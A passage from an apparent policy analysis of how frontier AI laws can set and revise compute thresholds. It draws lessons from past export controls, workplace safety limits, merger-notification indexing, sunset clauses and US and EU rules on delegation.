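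Desktop computers soon reached the limit. President Clinton announced a higher one in July 1999, but the waiting period kept it from taking effect until the following January. In between, Apple released the Power Mac G4, an ordinary desktop that exceeded the old limit. Congress cut the waiting period to 60 days in 2000. President Bush raised the licensing limit to 190,000 million operations per second in early 2002, almost a thousand times the 1991 figure.

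The FRONTIER Act's delay is 180 days too. In the 1990s, computer performance doubled roughly every 18 months, so it grew by about a quarter in that time. Training compute that grows fourfold a year doubles in 180 days. Congress wanted the delay in 1997 so that it had time to object, whereas the FRONTIER Act's delay gives companies time to adjust. But companies hardly need six months to prepare for a threshold increase that releases them from a duty.

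In 2006, about a decade after clusters had made the old measure a poor guide, the Commerce Department replaced it with "adjusted peak performance". This counts only high-precision floating-point operations and gives processors built for scientific work three times the weight of ordinary ones. The limit under the new measure also had to be raised, from 0.75 trillion weighted operations per second at the start to 70 trillion by the early 2020s.

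In 1995, Seymour Goodman, Peter Wolcott and Grey Burkhart of Stanford University worked out when a control like this can succeed. The limit has to be above the performance that anybody can easily buy, because officials can't control a common product, and below the performance that the dangerous applications need. As technology improves, the performance that anybody can buy rises, and once it passes what a weapons designer needs, no limit works. A compute threshold for AI faces a similar problem, because the compute that a dangerous model needs falls while the compute that ordinary companies use rises. Once the two amounts meet, a threshold that catches the dangerous models also catches many harmless ones.

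This history shows that a government can revise a numerical threshold many times over 15 years. But every revision relaxed the rule, so the regulated companies supported it. Presidents also had unusual freedom because export controls are part of foreign policy. A lower AI threshold would impose costs on companies that could lobby and sue.

American workplace safety law is a better guide to tightening. In 1989 the federal safety agency set new or stricter limits for 376 air contaminants in a single rule. A federal appeals court struck down the whole rule in 1992 because the agency had not shown, for each substance, that the existing risk was significant and that the new limit was feasible. The old limits, most of them from 1971, came back into force, and many still apply. These two examples fit the common expectation that officials find it easier to loosen a threshold than to tighten one,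 though they are too few to prove it.

### Letting a formula change the number

Automatic indexing lets a threshold change without an official's decision. American companies, for example, must notify the government of mergers above a certain size. That threshold has followed the size of the economy since 2005, rising from $50 million to $126.4 million by 2025 without a new vote. The same method would work for the revenue and spending tests in frontier AI laws, where inflation is the main worry.

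Compute is harder to index. Erben and colleagues consider a threshold ten times below the largest known training run. If the largest run is 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the threshold is 5 × 10^25, and it rises whenever someone trains a bigger model. They identify several problems. A company would not know what the threshold will be when its run finishes. A leading laboratory could influence the threshold by choosing when to disclose a very large run. Most seriously, the formula doesn't account for better algorithms.

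Legislators could address the first two problems by having an official calculate the threshold once a year and apply it only to training runs that start afterwards. The official could base it on the trend across many models, as Erben and colleagues also suggest, so that no single announcement moves it much. Accounting for better algorithms requires a different formula, one that lowers the threshold as the compute needed for a given ability falls.

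These formulas can produce very different thresholds within two years, even if both start at 10^26 FLOP. If the largest training runs grow fourfold a year, a threshold that follows them rises to 1.6 × 10^27. If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, a threshold that follows the ability drops to 1.1 × 10^25. The first threshold is then almost 150 times the second. The first formula would suit a legislature that wants to watch only the newest models, and the second would suit one that wants to keep covering a particular danger.

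Nobody has a reliable measurement to put into the second formula. Epoch AI's estimates range from 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold a year, and after two years the resulting thresholds would differ by a factor of almost nine. Whoever chose the estimate would in effect choose the threshold, so the formula would hide a decision that should be public. A formula could instead set a default that takes effect unless an official publishes reasons for a different number. That would keep a person responsible and prevent the threshold from going unchanged through neglect.

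### Expiry dates

A sunset clause ends a rule on a fixed date unless someone renews it. The testing programme in S. 2938 would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. Until then, the Secretary of Energy would have to send Congress a yearly plan that accounts for improvements in algorithmic efficiency. The Commission's power to change the AI Act's threshold has a weaker limit. It lasts five years from August 2024, then renews automatically for another five unless the Parliament or the Council objects.

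An expiry date is meant to force legislators to reconsider a rule they would otherwise forget, but a busy or divided legislature may let a good rule lapse. The Export Administration Act, the statute behind the computer controls, expired in 1994 without a prompt review. Apart from a short revival around 2000, presidents kept the controls going with emergency powers, a shakier legal basis, until Congress passed a permanent replacement in 2018. Seven years is also a long time for a compute threshold, because at a threefold yearly improvement the compute needed for a given ability would fall about 2,000-fold.

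Supporters can answer that only the number needs to expire, while the duties stay in force. Suppose a law sets the threshold at 10^26 FLOP for two years, after which it drops to 10^25 unless the regulator publishes a decision to keep or change it. Companies that want the higher number then have a reason to supply evidence, and if the regulator does nothing, more models come under scrutiny. An official could still renew the old number with boilerplate reasons, so the law would have to let courts or legislators test them.

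### How much a legislature can hand over

EU and American law both limit what a legislature can delegate. Under Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, a delegated act may change only "non-essential elements" of a law, and the law must define the purpose, content, scope and duration of the delegated power. The Court of Justice treats political choices that belong to the legislature as essential. A company could argue that a tenfold change to the threshold is such a choice, because it would determine whether dozens of developers have costly duties.

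The Commission has a fairly strong reply. Legislators defined systemic risk and high-impact capabilities themselves, and the compute threshold only creates a presumption that a provider can rebut. They also stated why the number may change and kept a veto. A change would be harder to defend the weaker its link to that purpose. For instance, a higher threshold meant only to help French and German companies would be harder to defend than one based on evidence about the most advanced models.

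In the United States, Congress must give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow when it delegates power. The Supreme Court last struck down a federal statute on this ground in 1935, and in 2025 it rejected such a challenge to a fund that subsidises telephone and internet service. The criteria in section 3(f) of the FRONTIER Act would very probably pass. Clear authority matters more since *Loper Bright* (2024), in which the Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear statutes but accepted that Congress can expressly let an agency define a term. An agency that tried to stretch a fixed definition of "frontier model" through guidance would therefore have a weak legal case.

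Congress can't copy the EU's objection period, however. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court held that one house of Congress cannot cancel an executive decision by its own vote, because anything with the force of law has to pass both houses and go to the president. Congress can pass a joint resolution against a new regulation, but the president whose administration wrote it can veto the resolution. American legislators therefore have less control than EU legislators after they delegate a power, which helps explain why they delegate less. S. 2938 solves this problem by requiring Congress to approve updates in advance, but this lets either house block an update by doing nothing.

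A legislature could keep more control by setting a floor and a ceiling in the statute. For example, Congress could let the Under Secretary move the threshold anywhere between 10^25 and 10^27 FLOP, with 180 days' notice to companies before a reduction and increases taking effect at once. Congress would then have approved in advance every threshold the Under Secretary could choose, and a start-up training a model with 10^24 FLOP would know that the threshold could not be lowered far enough to cover it. However, the floor would fail once a dangerous model could be trained with less compute. The Under Secretary would then need a different measure, which Congress would have to authorise, whereas the Commission could add a capability benchmark under its existing power.
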